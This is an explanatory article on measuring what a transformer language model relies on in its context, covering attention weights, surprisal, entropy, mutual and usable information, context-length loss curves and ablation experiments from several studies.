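# How researchers measure what a transformer relies on in its context: attention, entropy and mutual information

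## What does it mean for a prediction to depend on earlier tokens?

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next in a text. The standard design for large language models is the transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A model's context is the tokens it receives before the one it predicts, and can run to hundreds of thousands of words. One prediction may depend heavily on a name forty pages back, and the next may depend almost entirely on the previous two words.

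Researchers want to know which earlier tokens a prediction depends on, and by how much. A lawyer who asks a model to summarise a contract wants a summary of that contract, but a fluent summary could also reflect similar contracts in the training data. Researchers use two kinds of measures to study this. The first is based on attention weights, the numbers a transformer uses to mix information from different positions in the text. The second compares the model's predictions with and without part of the context, and expresses the difference in the units of information theory.

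### Tokens and next-token prediction

English tokens are mostly whole words, but words in other languages tend to break into smaller pieces. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title. In their simple example of prediction, a model given "So long and thanks for" assigns probability 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To generate text, a program draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the context and runs the model again. With "all" appended, the probabilities for the next word become 0.77 for "the", 0.17 for "your", 0.04 for "our" and 0.02 for "of".

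The context grows as the model writes. Halfway through an answer, it contains the user's question and the first half of the answer, and a prediction can depend on either.

### One attention head, step by step

Every token enters the network as a vector, a list of numbers that the model learned for that token in training, combined with a code for its position. Apart from the position code, this starting vector is the same in every sentence, so it can't show what a word like "it" refers to. An earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives an example in which "it" means the chicken in "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired" but the road in "...because it was too wide". The network needs information from other positions to tell which is meant, and in a transformer, attention heads bring that information in.

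Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built the first transformer, a translation system, around the following computation. Take a single head and a position i whose current vector is xᵢ. The head multiplies the vector at each position by three matrices of learned numbers, which gives three shorter vectors per position:

qᵢ = xᵢW_Q,  kᵢ = xᵢW_K,  vᵢ = xᵢW_V

The query q stands for a position in its role as the one now collecting material. The key k stands for a position as a candidate to collect from, and the value vector v is the material itself. To score position j as a source for position i, the head takes the dot product of i's query and j's key (multiply the two lists entry by entry, add up the results) and divides by the square root of dₖ, the length of those two vectors:

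sᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ / √dₖ

The division keeps the scores in a moderate range. If the entries of q and k were independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product would have variance dₖ. In the original model dₖ was 64, so the raw scores would have a standard deviation of 8. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that scores of that size leave the next step with almost no gradient to train on.

That next step is the softmax, which turns the scores into positive shares that sum to 1:

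αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(sᵢ₁) + … + exp(sᵢᵢ))

The share αᵢⱼ is the attention weight that position i gives to position j. Finally the head adds up the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight:

headᵢ = αᵢ₁v₁ + αᵢ₂v₂ + … + αᵢᵢvᵢ

With the queries, keys and values for all positions stacked into the matrices Q, K and V, the whole computation is Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√dₖ)V.

Suppose a head at the third position computes scores of 2, 1 and 0 for the three positions it can attend to. The softmax turns these into weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Suppose also that each value vector holds a single number, which is unrealistic but simplifies the arithmetic, and that these numbers are 0.1, 3 and −1. The head's result is then about 0.07 + 0.73 − 0.09 = 0.71. The first position has two thirds of the weight but contributes only 0.07, while the second has a quarter of the weight and contributes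 0.73. The weights are also relative, so if the first score rose from 2 to 4, the second and third weights would fall even though nothing about those two tokens had changed.

The sums above stop at position i because of the causal mask. During training a transformer processes all positions of a text in parallel, so without a mask the head at position i could copy the next token, which the model has to predict. Vaswani and colleagues prevent this by setting the score of every later position to minus infinity before the softmax. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so later positions get no weight.

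### From heads to a prediction

A head's result passes through one more learned matrix, W_O, which brings it back to the full vector length (512 in the original model). The model then adds it to the vector that was already at that position. This addition is the residual connection. After the attention heads comes a feedforward network, which transforms each position's vector separately, and the model adds its result in the same way. Leaving aside a rescaling step called layer normalization, one layer of a transformer does this:

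x′ᵢ = xᵢ + (the outputs of all heads at i)
x″ᵢ = x′ᵢ + feedforward(x′ᵢ)

The original transformer had 8 heads in each layer and 6 layers in the part that generates text. Jurafsky and Martin say language models usually have 12 to 96 layers or more. After the final layer, the model multiplies the vector at the last position by another matrix to get one score for each token in its vocabulary. Another softmax then turns those scores into probabilities for the next token.

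In the Anthropic study *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) worked out what this additive design implies. They call the running sum at each position the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the token's starting vector plus the output of every layer so far. Vaswani and colleagues had described a layer's heads as stacked together and multiplied by one large matrix, but the arithmetic is the same if each head works alone and adds its own contribution to the stream. In this view, a head moves information from the stream at one position to the stream at another.

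Attention is the only part of the network that moves information between positions, since the feedforward part processes each position separately. An earlier token can therefore influence a later prediction only through attention heads, which is why attention weights look promising as a measure of reliance. Vaswani and colleagues suggested that attention could make models easier to interpret, and reported that the behavior of many heads in their model seemed related to the syntax and meaning of the sentence.

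However, the same architecture makes the weights hard to interpret, partly because there are so many of them. BERT-base, a much-studied transformer from 2018, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so the attention one word gives to another is 144 separate numbers.

The most recent token also has a path to the output that involves no attention. Elhage and colleagues show this with a zero-layer transformer, which computes scores for the next token directly from the current token's starting vector. Such a model can at best learn which tokens tend to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Larger transformers keep this direct path because the residual connections carry the starting vector through to the output.

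Above the first layer, a position no longer represents only its own token. The stream at "road" may contain information that heads in earlier layers copied from "chicken", and a head that attends to "road" may be reading that information. Elhage and colleagues also point out that the query and key matrices determine which positions a head reads from, while the value and output matrices separately determine what information it takes from them. Attention weights show only which positions the head reads from.

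### Surprisal, entropy and mutual information

The other family of measures uses only the model's output probabilities, not its internal workings. Suppose the model gives the next token a probability of 0.05 without a certain earlier sentence and 0.40 with it. These measures use the two probabilities to calculate how much the sentence contributed to the prediction.

Information theory answers with logarithms. The surprisal of a token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it:

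surprisal(y) = −log p(y | context)

A token with probability 1 has surprisal 0, and less probable tokens have higher surprisal. In the example, the surprisal is 4.32 bits without the sentence and 1.32 bits with it, so the sentence supplies 3 bits. Equivalently, the sentence raises the token's probability by a factor of 8, which is 2 to the power of 3.

The unit depends on the base of the logarithm. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1957; first published in 1948) uses base 2 for bits and base e for natural units, now usually called nats. Changing the base only multiplies every value by a constant. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so the 3 bits in the example are about 2.08 nats. Machine-learning software mostly uses nats, and figures from two papers can be compared directly only if they are in the same unit.

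Averaging surprisal over the N tokens of a text gives the cross-entropy, which machine-learning papers usually call the loss:

cross-entropy = −(1/N) Σ log p(yₙ | context of yₙ)

Training a language model consists largely of lowering this number. Some authors instead report perplexity, which is 2 raised to the cross-entropy in bits (or e raised to the cross-entropy in nats). A perplexity of 20 means the model does as well, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens each time. If the model gave every token in a text a probability of 0.05, the perplexity would be 20. If it gave each token 0.40, the perplexity would be 2.5.

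Surprisal needs to know which token actually came. Entropy does not, because it is a property of the predicted distribution alone, namely the surprisal that the distribution expects on average under itself:

H(p) = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

For the four continuations of "So long and thanks for", the entropy is 1.75 bits, close to the 2 bits it would be if all four words were equally likely. After "all" is added, it falls to 1.02 bits because the model puts most of its probability on "the". Low entropy means a confident prediction, which can still be wrong. Attention weights are also positive numbers that sum to 1, so the same formula applies to them. The result, called attention entropy, measures how widely a head spreads its weight over positions, not how uncertain the model is about the next token.

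To compare two distributions, researchers use the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler):

D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log (p(y)/q(y))

D(p‖q) is zero when p and q are equal and positive otherwise, and it generally differs from D(q‖p). If text follows the distribution p and a model predicts q, the model's expected cross-entropy is the entropy of p plus D(p‖q). No model can therefore get its expected loss below the entropy of the text, and any excess comes from the difference between q and p.

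In the earlier example, the sentence raised one token's probability from 0.05 to 0.40, a gain of 3 bits if that token comes next. The combined probability of all other tokens fell from 0.95 to 0.60. If they all shrank in equal proportion and one of them comes next, the sentence was misleading, because it lowered that token's log probability by log₂(0.95/0.60) = 0.66 bits. Under the new distribution, the gain of 3 bits has probability 0.40 and the loss of 0.66 bits has probability 0.60, so the average gain is 0.80 bits. This average is the KL divergence from the new distribution to the old one. The 3 bits measure the sentence's effect on the token that came next, while the 0.80 bits measure how far the whole prediction moved. Both figures are correct, but papers that report one cannot be compared directly with papers that report the other.

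Mutual information takes the average one step further, over everything the context might have been. For a piece of context C and a next token Y,

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

where H(Y | C) is the entropy of Y that remains, on average, once C is known. If the next word is "he" or "she" with equal probability, and an earlier name always settles which, the name and the pronoun share 1 bit. The pointwise version concerns one particular context c and one particular token y:

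pmi(c; y) = log (p(y | c)/p(y))

The 3 bits in the worked example are a pointwise value, with the rest of the context held fixed in both probabilities. Pointwise values can be negative, as in the misleading case, but mutual information is never negative.

These definitions assume true probabilities, which nobody has for English, so researchers use a model's estimates instead. Subtracting the model's loss with a sentence from its loss without it gives an estimate of mutual information that can be too high or too low, because the model may predict badly in either case or both. In the strict definition, the prediction without the sentence is an average over all the sentences that might have stood in its place. Running the model on a text with the sentence missing does not compute that average, and a model that rarely saw such gaps in training may predict badly for that reason alone.

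### Four senses of "the model uses this token"

Suppose a novel names its gardener, Tomas, on page 3, and on page 200 a model has to continue the words "the gardener, whose name was". The statement that the model uses the early "Tomas" could mean four different things.

A linguist who says that a prediction depends on an earlier token may mean that the token gives information about later text. Characters in novels keep their names, so a name on page 3 reduces uncertainty about a name on page 200. Mutual information measures this dependence, which exists in the novels whether or not anyone trains a model on them.

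Someone who builds models may mean that a model of a given kind can extract information from the earlier tokens. This can be false even when the mutual information is high. If a novel printed a name in cipher, a reader with unlimited computing power could break the cipher, so the mutual information would be as high as if the name were in plain text, but a given transformer might get nothing from it. The information a class of models can get from an input is called usable information. Researchers estimate it by measuring how much the loss drops, over many texts, when models of that class receive the input.

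When someone looking at a heat map of attention weights says that a prediction depends on "Tomas", they mean that some head at the last position gives "Tomas" a large weight. This kind of dependence, routing, is the easiest of the four to observe because the weights come from a single run of the model and nothing has to be removed.

An engineer may mean that changing the token changes the output. To test this, the engineer deletes "Tomas" or replaces it with "Pavel", runs the model again, and measures either the change in surprisal for the actual next token or the KL divergence between the two predicted distributions. The result shows cause and effect only for that model, text and change. The test can miss a dependence if page 50 names the gardener again, because deleting either mention alone may leave the prediction unchanged.

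Attention weights by themselves thus measure only routing. Comparing predictions with and without a token can measure the other three senses of dependence. On a single text, the comparison measures the token's effect. Averaged over many texts, it measures usable information, provided the models have learned to predict both with and without the token. It would measure how informative the token is only if the model's probabilities were the true ones.

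BERT supplies a case in which routing and effect come apart. Unlike the models described so far, BERT fills in missing words using text on both sides, and its input contains separator tokens that mark where one passage ends. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, discuss an earlier finding by Clark and colleagues: many heads give these separators remarkably large weights, yet changing the weights does not affect which words BERT fills in. Their explanation is the arithmetic of the small example above. What a head adds to the stream is the weight times the transformed value vector, and if that vector is close to zero, a large weight on it delivers almost nothing. (The test altered the weights and left the separators in place, so it shows that the routing had little effect, which is slightly less than showing that the tokens had none.)

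A prediction can also depend on a token that the last position does not attend to. A head in an early layer may copy "Tomas" from page 3 into the residual stream at a later mention of the gardener, and a head in a higher layer may then copy it from there to the last position. Replacing "Tomas" with "Pavel" on page 3 would then change the prediction, even if no head at the last position gave that page any weight.

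## How much does a longer context reduce a model's uncertainty?

The simplest way to measure how much a model gains from its context is to vary the context's length. Researchers take a large sample of text, give the model only the 10 tokens before each token it has to predict, and record the average surprisal. They then repeat this with 100 tokens and with 1,000. The average surprisal falls steeply at first as the context grows, then more and more slowly. Some researchers plot the entropy of the model's predictions against context length instead.

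If the model's probabilities were the true ones, each drop on the loss curve would have an exact meaning. Call the next token Y, the nearest 100 tokens N, and the 900 tokens before those F. The drop from the shorter context to the longer one is

H(Y | N) − H(Y | N, F) = I(Y; F | N)

The reduction in uncertainty from a longer context is the conditional mutual information between the added far tokens F and the next token Y, given the near tokens N. It measures the information about Y that F adds to what the near tokens already provide. It is zero if the far tokens only repeat what the near ones contain.

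A real model's expected loss exceeds the true entropy by a KL divergence. Writing D for that excess at each length, the measured drop is

I(Y; F | N) + D(short) − D(long)

Suppose the true entropy is 3.0 bits with the short context and 2.8 bits with the long one, and the model's losses are 3.3 and 2.9 bits. The measured drop is 0.4 bits, twice the true drop, because the model's loss exceeds the entropy by more with the short context. If the loss with the long context were 3.2 bits instead, the measured drop would be 0.1 bits, half the true drop. Each loss is an upper bound on the corresponding entropy, but the difference between the losses is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true drop.

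This bias can be large. Barenholtz (2026), in *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language*, gave the open models Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B sequences of tokens drawn independently at random, so earlier tokens carried no information about the next one. Perplexity still fell as the context grew, about as steeply as it does for natural text. Presumably the models' predictions are initially suited to ordinary prose and adapt to the random tokens as the context grows.

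### Shannon's guessing game

People were the first predictors measured this way. Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) used a 27-symbol alphabet of letters and the space. Frequency tables gave 4.03 bits per symbol with no context, 3.32 bits with one preceding letter known, and about 3.1 with two. The tables went no further, so for longer contexts Shannon relied on ordinary readers' knowledge of English.

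In Shannon's experiment, a subject sees the text up to some point and guesses the next letter until the guess is right, while the experimenter records how many guesses each letter took. In one passage of 102 symbols, the subject guessed 79 correctly on the first try. An identical twin of the subject, who would make the same guesses in the same order, could reconstruct the passage from these numbers alone, so the numbers carry as much information as the text. The entropy of their frequencies is therefore an upper bound on the entropy of the next letter given the context, even when the guesser is poor. Shannon also derived a lower bound, but proved it only for an ideal guesser.

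Shannon tested the effect of length on 100 passages from a biography of Thomas Jefferson. With 14 letters known, the first guess was right 60 times out of 100, and the bounds were 1.2 and 2.1 bits. With about 100 letters known, it was right 80 times, and the bounds were 0.6 and 1.3 bits. The estimates are noisy because the samples were small. The upper bound rises from 2.2 to 2.8 bits between five and six known letters, though an extra letter can't hurt an ideal predictor.

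A number of guesses gives only the rank of the right letter. Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, had subjects bet on the next symbol at 27-for-1 odds, so that the stakes revealed probabilities as well. If the subject starts with a capital of 1 and has Sₙ after n bets, the estimate in bits per symbol is

(1 − (1/n) log₂₇ Sₙ) · log₂ 27

If a gambler always bets all their capital, this equals the average surprisal of the text under the gambler's bets, which is the same quantity as a language model's loss.

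### Ten thousand characters of English

Shannon thought the entropy levelled off at around 100 letters of context. In 1990 Wolfgang Hilberg argued that the same data fit a continuing decline, roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the context length. Experiments with human subjects couldn't settle the question because it required testing predictions with thousands of letters of context.

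Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, played the game with four transformers: OLMo 2 1B, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3 8B, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model they trained themselves. Their texts came from nine collections, including the web pages of the C4 corpus, English Wikipedia, BBC news, stories with their summaries, and poetry. For the main curves, they used contexts up to 4,096 tokens long, or 2,048 for their own model. Because the models split text into tokens differently, they converted lengths into characters, at four to five characters per token.

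On C4, the loss at 100 characters lies within Shannon's bounds. The loss keeps falling up to the longest contexts, beyond 10,000 characters, but much more slowly than the short-context data would suggest. Three of the four models agree almost perfectly beyond 1,000 characters. They disagree more below 100, where one might expect spelling and grammar to make prediction easy. Poetry has a higher loss than web text or Wikipedia, and its curve, unlike C4's, seems to level off.

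As the context grows, average predictive entropy falls and the shape of its distribution across tokens changes. A separate group of tokens appears with entropy close to zero, meaning that the model is almost certain of them. About half the decline in the average comes from the growth of this group, and the other half comes from a slow shift toward lower entropy among the remaining tokens.

In the model that the researchers trained themselves, the loss at short context lengths came close to its final value early in training, while the loss at long lengths kept falling slowly. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. A model can use tokens n positions back only if its training text is large enough for the correlation at that distance to stand out from sampling noise. The correlation shrinks roughly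 as n^−β, and the noise shrinks as one over the square root of the number of training tokens P. Setting the two equal gives a usable horizon that grows as P^(1/(2β)). For TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories, they measured β = 0.88, so a horizon ten times as long requires about 58 times as much text.

They then trained models from scratch and tested them on the same kind of text. As the training data grew, the losses at short context lengths converged, and the limiting curves agreed across several architectures, including some non-transformers. This is good evidence that the early part of the curve reflects the text rather than the models. But that part covers only a few tens of tokens, the longest context at which the losses converged even with their largest training sets.

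The evidence for the long tail on C4 is weaker. Cagnetta and colleagues object that the models in the entropy-of-English study were trained on one mixture of texts and tested on another, so their losses need not converge to the entropy of either. Part of the decline may also come from position in the document, because Scheibner and colleagues took a single stretch from near the start of each C4 document. A prediction with 4,000 tokens of context therefore also lies about 4,000 tokens into its document, and the later parts of long web pages may be easier to predict anyway.

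The researchers interpret the decline as evidence of direct dependencies across nearly 10,000 characters. If no character depended directly on anything more than R characters back, the loss would stop falling once the context reached R characters. But distant text can also help more generally, by showing what sort of document it belongs to. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026), a theoretical paper, attributes the slow decline to remaining uncertainty about the grammar that generates a text. On that account, each further token narrows down the grammar a little, and no particular distant word has to matter much.

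### Entropy curves for single books

A curve for one book can differ greatly from an average over thousands of documents. In *Measuring and Analyzing Intelligence via Contextual Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Shim (2025) computed predictive entropy over the opening 1,600 tokens of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, *Ulysses* and Kant's *Critique of Judgement*, with 1,000 windows at each context length. The table gives the average entropy in bits per token.

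| Model | Book | 3 tokens | 30 tokens | 90 tokens | 600 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (70.6B) | *Alice* | 11.63 | 1.40 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| | *Ulysses* | 11.21 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| | Kant | 11.58 | 3.16 | 1.67 | 1.53 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8.19B) | *Alice* | 5.50 | 2.66 | 1.37 | 1.38 |
| | *Ulysses* | 5.74 | 3.96 | 3.74 | 3.56 |
| | Kant | 5.68 | 3.62 | 3.00 | 2.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7.62B) | *Alice* | 6.30 | 2.43 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
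| | *Ulysses* | 6.32 | 4.39 | 4.22 | 3.70 |
| | Kant | 6.42 | 3.76 | 3.26 | 3.25 |

To compare models, Shim averages each model's predictions over all 1,000 windows and divides each value by the entropy of that average. The ratio is near 1 if the model predicts much the same spread of tokens whatever the context, and near 0 if each context makes the model almost certain of the next token. The paper calls the plot of this ratio against context length an entropy decay curve. For Llama on *Alice*, the ratio falls from 0.87 to 0.015.

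Shim takes that collapse as strong evidence that the model had memorised the book. This is plausible, since a reader who didn't know *Alice* by heart could hardly be so sure of nearly every word. The same reasoning should apply to *Ulysses*, where Llama's ratio falls to 0.027, although the paper treats that novel as a difficult text. In such cases the model uses the context mainly to find its place in a memorised book, and predicts the words that follow from its parameters.

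The large model's entropy of 11.6 bits after three tokens is also suspicious. It is equivalent to choosing among about 3,100 equally likely tokens, and the two smaller models have far lower entropy after the same three tokens. The large model may simply handle three-token fragments badly, though Shim describes it as open to many continuations. Both this weakness and the memorisation would raise the paper's summary score, which is the ratio at 3 tokens multiplied by one minus the ratio at 600. Llama has the highest score on all three books.

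Windows of different lengths also end at different places in the book, so Shim repeated the measurement for Llama on three stretches of *Alice*. Across them, the ratio stayed between 0.015 and 0.017 at 600 tokens and barely changed at 3 tokens, so position matters little, at least in this book. These figures don't measure whether the confident predictions were correct.

### Two tokens, two blocks and the memory a model needs

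An older way to study long-range structure, without a language model, is to count how often each pair of characters occurs at a distance d and compute the mutual information between the two characters. Scheibner and colleagues did this for 93 characters with about a billion samples. The mutual information drops sharply over the first 5 to 10 characters, but a small amount remains over thousands of characters. On C4 this remainder falls roughly as d^−0.12, so a tenfold increase in distance lowers it by only about a quarter. On Wikipedia the remainder is smaller and seems to fall faster after about 1,000 characters.

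*L2M* (Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this two-point measure reveals little about what a model must remember. Its example is a text in which every token is the same as the first, and the first is equally likely to be any of M tokens. A predictor needs only the previous token, yet any two tokens share log M of mutual information at any distance, which looks like an extreme long-range dependency. The paper instead proposes a two-block measure, the mutual information between the first and second halves of a passage of length L. In the example, this stays at log M however long the passage gets, which correctly shows that there is only one fact to carry from the first half to the second. The paper also constructs two families of probability distributions with the same two-point decay. The two-block information grows as a power of L in one family and only as the logarithm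 of L in the other.

The two-block quantity is closely related to the loss curve. By the chain rule, it is the sum of how much each token's entropy in the second half falls when the first half is added to its context. These reductions can add up even if each one is tiny. If the gap between the entropy at context length n and its floor shrinks as n^−γ, and the statistics are the same throughout the text, the sum grows as L^(1−γ). Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ at about 0.33 on TinyStories and 0.27 on Wikipedia text, which would give growth of around L^0.7 if the same decline continued to longer contexts.

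Chen and colleagues estimated the two-block information directly with the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, on books from before 1919 and on Wikipedia. They subtracted the model's surprisal for the second half given the first from its surprisal for the second half alone. The error is again a difference of two KL divergences, and they identify one source of it. The model's input normally begins with a special marker for the start of a document, but the second half often begins mid-sentence, so the surprisal of its first tokens is too high. They corrected the first two tokens with frequency counts. They also ran a second estimator, which pairs each second half with first halves from other passages. Both estimators gave a power law over thousands of tokens, with an exponent that Chen and colleagues think is probably too low.

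They conclude that if the two-block information grows as L^β, a model's memory must grow at least that fast, or the model will at some length start to miss dependencies. This is because a model predicting the second half of a text can use only the information about the first half that it has stored, and a fixed number of entries, each of limited precision, can hold only so many bits. A transformer stores a key and a value vector for every earlier token, so its memory grows in proportion to L. State space models such as Mamba compress the past into a state of fixed size, so they must be made larger as texts get longer.

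In an experiment with models trained on books in sequences of 4,096 tokens, a transformer with 125 million parameters and a Mamba model with 130 million performed about equally well early in the sequence, but the transformer did better later on. A 355-million-parameter transformer started behind a Mamba model more than twice its size and caught up at later positions. A model needs enough memory to benefit from a longer context, but memory alone is not sufficient, because a transformer stores every earlier token and may still fail to use them. For any given context length, a fixed-size state, like Mamba's, can also provide enough memory if it is large enough.

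### How much of the stored information is local

Most of the drop in the loss curve comes from the first few tokens, and the vectors inside the network show a similar pattern. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking et al., 2026) measures how much information the vectors at each layer contain about the current token and the few before it. Its estimator compares each vector's direction with 100 random directions and turns the similarities into shares that sum to 1. Averaging these shares over many vectors gives a distribution, whose entropy measures how varied the vectors are. The paper then repeats the calculation for vectors that have the same current token, the same last two tokens, and so on up to four. The fall in entropy is the mutual information between the vectors and that stretch of text.

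For two tokens the chain rule separates the parts:

I(Z; xₜ, xₜ₋₁) = I(Z; xₜ) + I(Z; xₜ₋₁ | xₜ)

Here Z is the vector, xₜ is the current token and xₜ₋₁ is the previous token. The second term is the information the vector contains about the previous token beyond what the current token provides. In the OLMo 2 models, on samples from C4 with contexts of up to 512 tokens, most of the information was about the last four tokens. The 1-billion-parameter version held more information about the current token alone, and less about its context, than the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions.

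Across 47 open models, those with less single-token information and more information from the preceding two or three tokens scored higher on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. The correlation between single-token information and the average score was −0.38. This correlation is modest, and the models also differ in size and training data, so it doesn't show that storing more context caused the higher scores.

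The finding that most information is local also needs some caution. Many four-token sequences occur only a few times in the sample, and an average over few vectors tends to have lower entropy than an average over many, so rare sequences will look more informative than they are. Conklin and colleagues call their four-token estimates noisy, and they could not compute estimates for longer sequences. Any information the vectors hold about the other 508 tokens is left unexplained.

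### Which tokens, and whose plateau?

An average drop of 0.01 bits per token between two context lengths could mean that every token became slightly easier to predict, or that one token in a thousand became easier by 10 bits, perhaps because a name from an early page came up again. The curve of average uncertainty against context length is the same in both cases. It also doesn't separate the effect of particular words from the effect of their order.

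To isolate the effect of token order, Barenholtz gave the two models up to 1,024 tokens of text preceding a 30-token target, once intact and once with the same tokens in random order. The targets came from the middle of 449 documents, one per document, from ten collections in seven languages. The extra benefit of intact order per added token fell roughly in proportion to one over the distance from the target. By that rule, the tokens from 10 to 100 positions back contribute about as much in total as those from 100 to 1,000 back. This near-equality depends partly on the unit of measurement. The exponent on distance is 1.04 in perplexity but 1.18 in nats, and at 1.18 each tenfold band contributes only about two thirds as much as the next closer band. Scrambled text may also lead a model to expect more scrambled text, which would exaggerate the benefit of order.

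Barenholtz also removed earlier sentences one at a time. About 90% of removals close to the target made the prediction worse, as did 55–60% of removals beyond 500 tokens. The influence seems to be spread over many sentences, with recent ones counting most. But random changes in either direction would make the prediction worse 50% of the time, so the evidence that any single distant sentence matters is weak. Experiments that remove or alter chosen features of the context, as Khandelwal and colleagues did in 2018, test what a model relies on more directly than any curve of total loss.

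A plateau is just as ambiguous, because the more distant text may contain no further useful information or the model may be unable to use it. Scheibner and colleagues leave open whether the plateau in poetry comes from the poems or from the models' training data. Another possibility is that 8,000 characters of context span several short poems, so the distant text often belongs to a different work.

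The network's internal limits could also produce a plateau. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, compressed the internal vectors of Llama 3.2-1B into strings of bits and estimated their entropy at positions from 1 to 1,024. In every layer, the entropy rose with the number of preceding tokens and then levelled off, later in deeper layers. They infer that each layer has a fixed capacity and discards or distorts whatever exceeds it. But the loss can keep falling after the vector at the current position is full, because the transformer's attention heads can also retrieve information from earlier positions.

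## What kinds of information in the context can a model use?

A loss curve can show that 500 more tokens of context improve a model's predictions, but not which information in those tokens helped. The model may need whole sentences in their original order, or it may do equally well with a list of the names they mention. Researchers test this with ablation, in which they remove some of the information, for example by shuffling the words of the context or deleting everything except the nouns, and measure how much of the improvement disappears. The result depends partly on whether the model saw text altered in the same way during training.

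### Usable information

Mutual information also counts information that no real model could extract. *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?* (O'Connor and Andreas, 2021) gives the example of a text that contains a user's hashed password, "ave$@To9!", and then continues "The user's password is". A hash function turns a password into a scrambled string, and nobody knows an efficient way to reverse it. Only a few passwords produce this string, so the hash has high mutual information with the password, but it doesn't help any language model predict the password.

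Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined a measure that leaves out such inaccessible information. Let V be a class of models, such as all transformers with a given architecture. The lowest expected loss that any model f in the class can reach when it predicts Y from X is

H_V(Y | X) = min E[−log f(Y | X)], over all f in V

and H_V(Y) is the lowest loss the class can reach without X. The usable information from X to Y is the difference:

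I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Usable information equals mutual information if V contains every possible function. If V contains only programs that finish in a reasonable time, a password's hash gives almost no usable information about the password, although the password gives a great deal about the hash. Mutual information, however, is the same in both directions.

Usable information can't be negative, because the definition requires every class of models to include some that ignore their input. Computation can increase usable information. For example, decrypting a message makes its content usable to a language model, though it can't raise the mutual information between the message and anything else.

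### The share of the gain that an ablation removes

In principle, measuring the usable information in extra context takes two models of the same kind, one trained with the extra context and one without it. O'Connor and Andreas added a third model, trained with an ablated version of the extra context. Their measure, ablated information, is the share of the gain that the ablation removes:

A = (L_ablated − L_full) / (L_none − L_full)

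Suppose the loss is 3.00 without the extra context, 2.90 with it, and 2.93 with it ablated. The extra context lowers the loss by 0.10, and the ablation reverses 0.03 of that reduction, so A is 0.03/0.10 = 0.3. A is 0 when the ablation removes nothing the models could use, and 1 when the ablated context helps no more than having no extra context.

O'Connor and Andreas used the architecture of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and trained every model from scratch on WikiText-103, which contains about 103 million words of English Wikipedia. The extra context was a block of 512 tokens. A separator and up to 512 tokens of unaltered text followed it, and only predictions in this text counted toward the loss. The mid-range results cover the first 256 tokens after the block, and the long-range results cover the next 256, so at least 256 intact tokens separate the altered block from any token predicted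 in the long-range condition. The experiments reveal little about grammar within a sentence, because the nearest words usually stay intact.

The table gives the share of usable information that each change to the block removed, measured on text the models had not seen in training.

| Change to the 512-token block | Mid-range | Long-range |
|---|---|---|
| All words shuffled | 41% | 84% |
| Groups of three words shuffled across the block | 31% | 50% |
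| Groups of three words shuffled within each sentence | 16% | 35% |
| Words shuffled within each group of three | 14% | 41% |
| Sentences shuffled, each one left intact | 17% | 14% |
| Block replaced by the 512 tokens before it | 55% | 69% |
| Only names and quantities kept | 39% | 31% |
| Only nouns kept | 20% | less than 0 |

Shuffling the words within groups of three removed only 14% of the usable information at mid-range, even though it can change a sentence's meaning by turning "man bites dog" into "dog bites man". The order of the sentences mattered little at either mid-range or long range. Which words were near each other mattered most, since shuffling all the words removed 84% of the usable information at long range, while shuffling whole sentences removed 14%.

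The replacement test checks whether distant text helps only by revealing the topic. The 512 tokens before the block usually share its subject, vocabulary and style, but they recovered less than half of the gain. Names and quantities alone recovered more, and nouns alone recovered more still. A list of nouns has no grammar, but it keeps the two halves of a name such as "Pierre Vinken" together, which may explain why the nouns in order helped more than all the words in random order.

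The paper's abstract reports losses below 15% from shuffling words within sentences and from keeping only nouns. Its body reports higher losses, with 55% from shuffling at long range and 20% from keeping only nouns at mid-range.

All these percentages are shares of a small gain. Lengthening the context from 256 to 768 tokens lowered perplexity by only about 4%, or 0.04 nats per token, so a difference of three percentage points between two ablations is about a thousandth of a nat. The experiments also didn't measure how much the models relied on the nearest few hundred tokens, which provide most of the reduction in loss.

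### Ablation in training and ablation at test time

An earlier method, which needs less computation, is to train one model on ordinary text and alter the context only when testing it. *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (Khandelwal, He and colleagues, 2018) did this with an LSTM, a type of network that reads text from left to right and stores what it has read in a state of fixed size. Limiting the context to about 150 tokens of newspaper text, or 250 tokens of Wikipedia, raised perplexity by only 1%. Shuffling the words more than 50 tokens back had no effect. Replacing those words with unrelated text raised the loss, so the model used the distant words but not their order.

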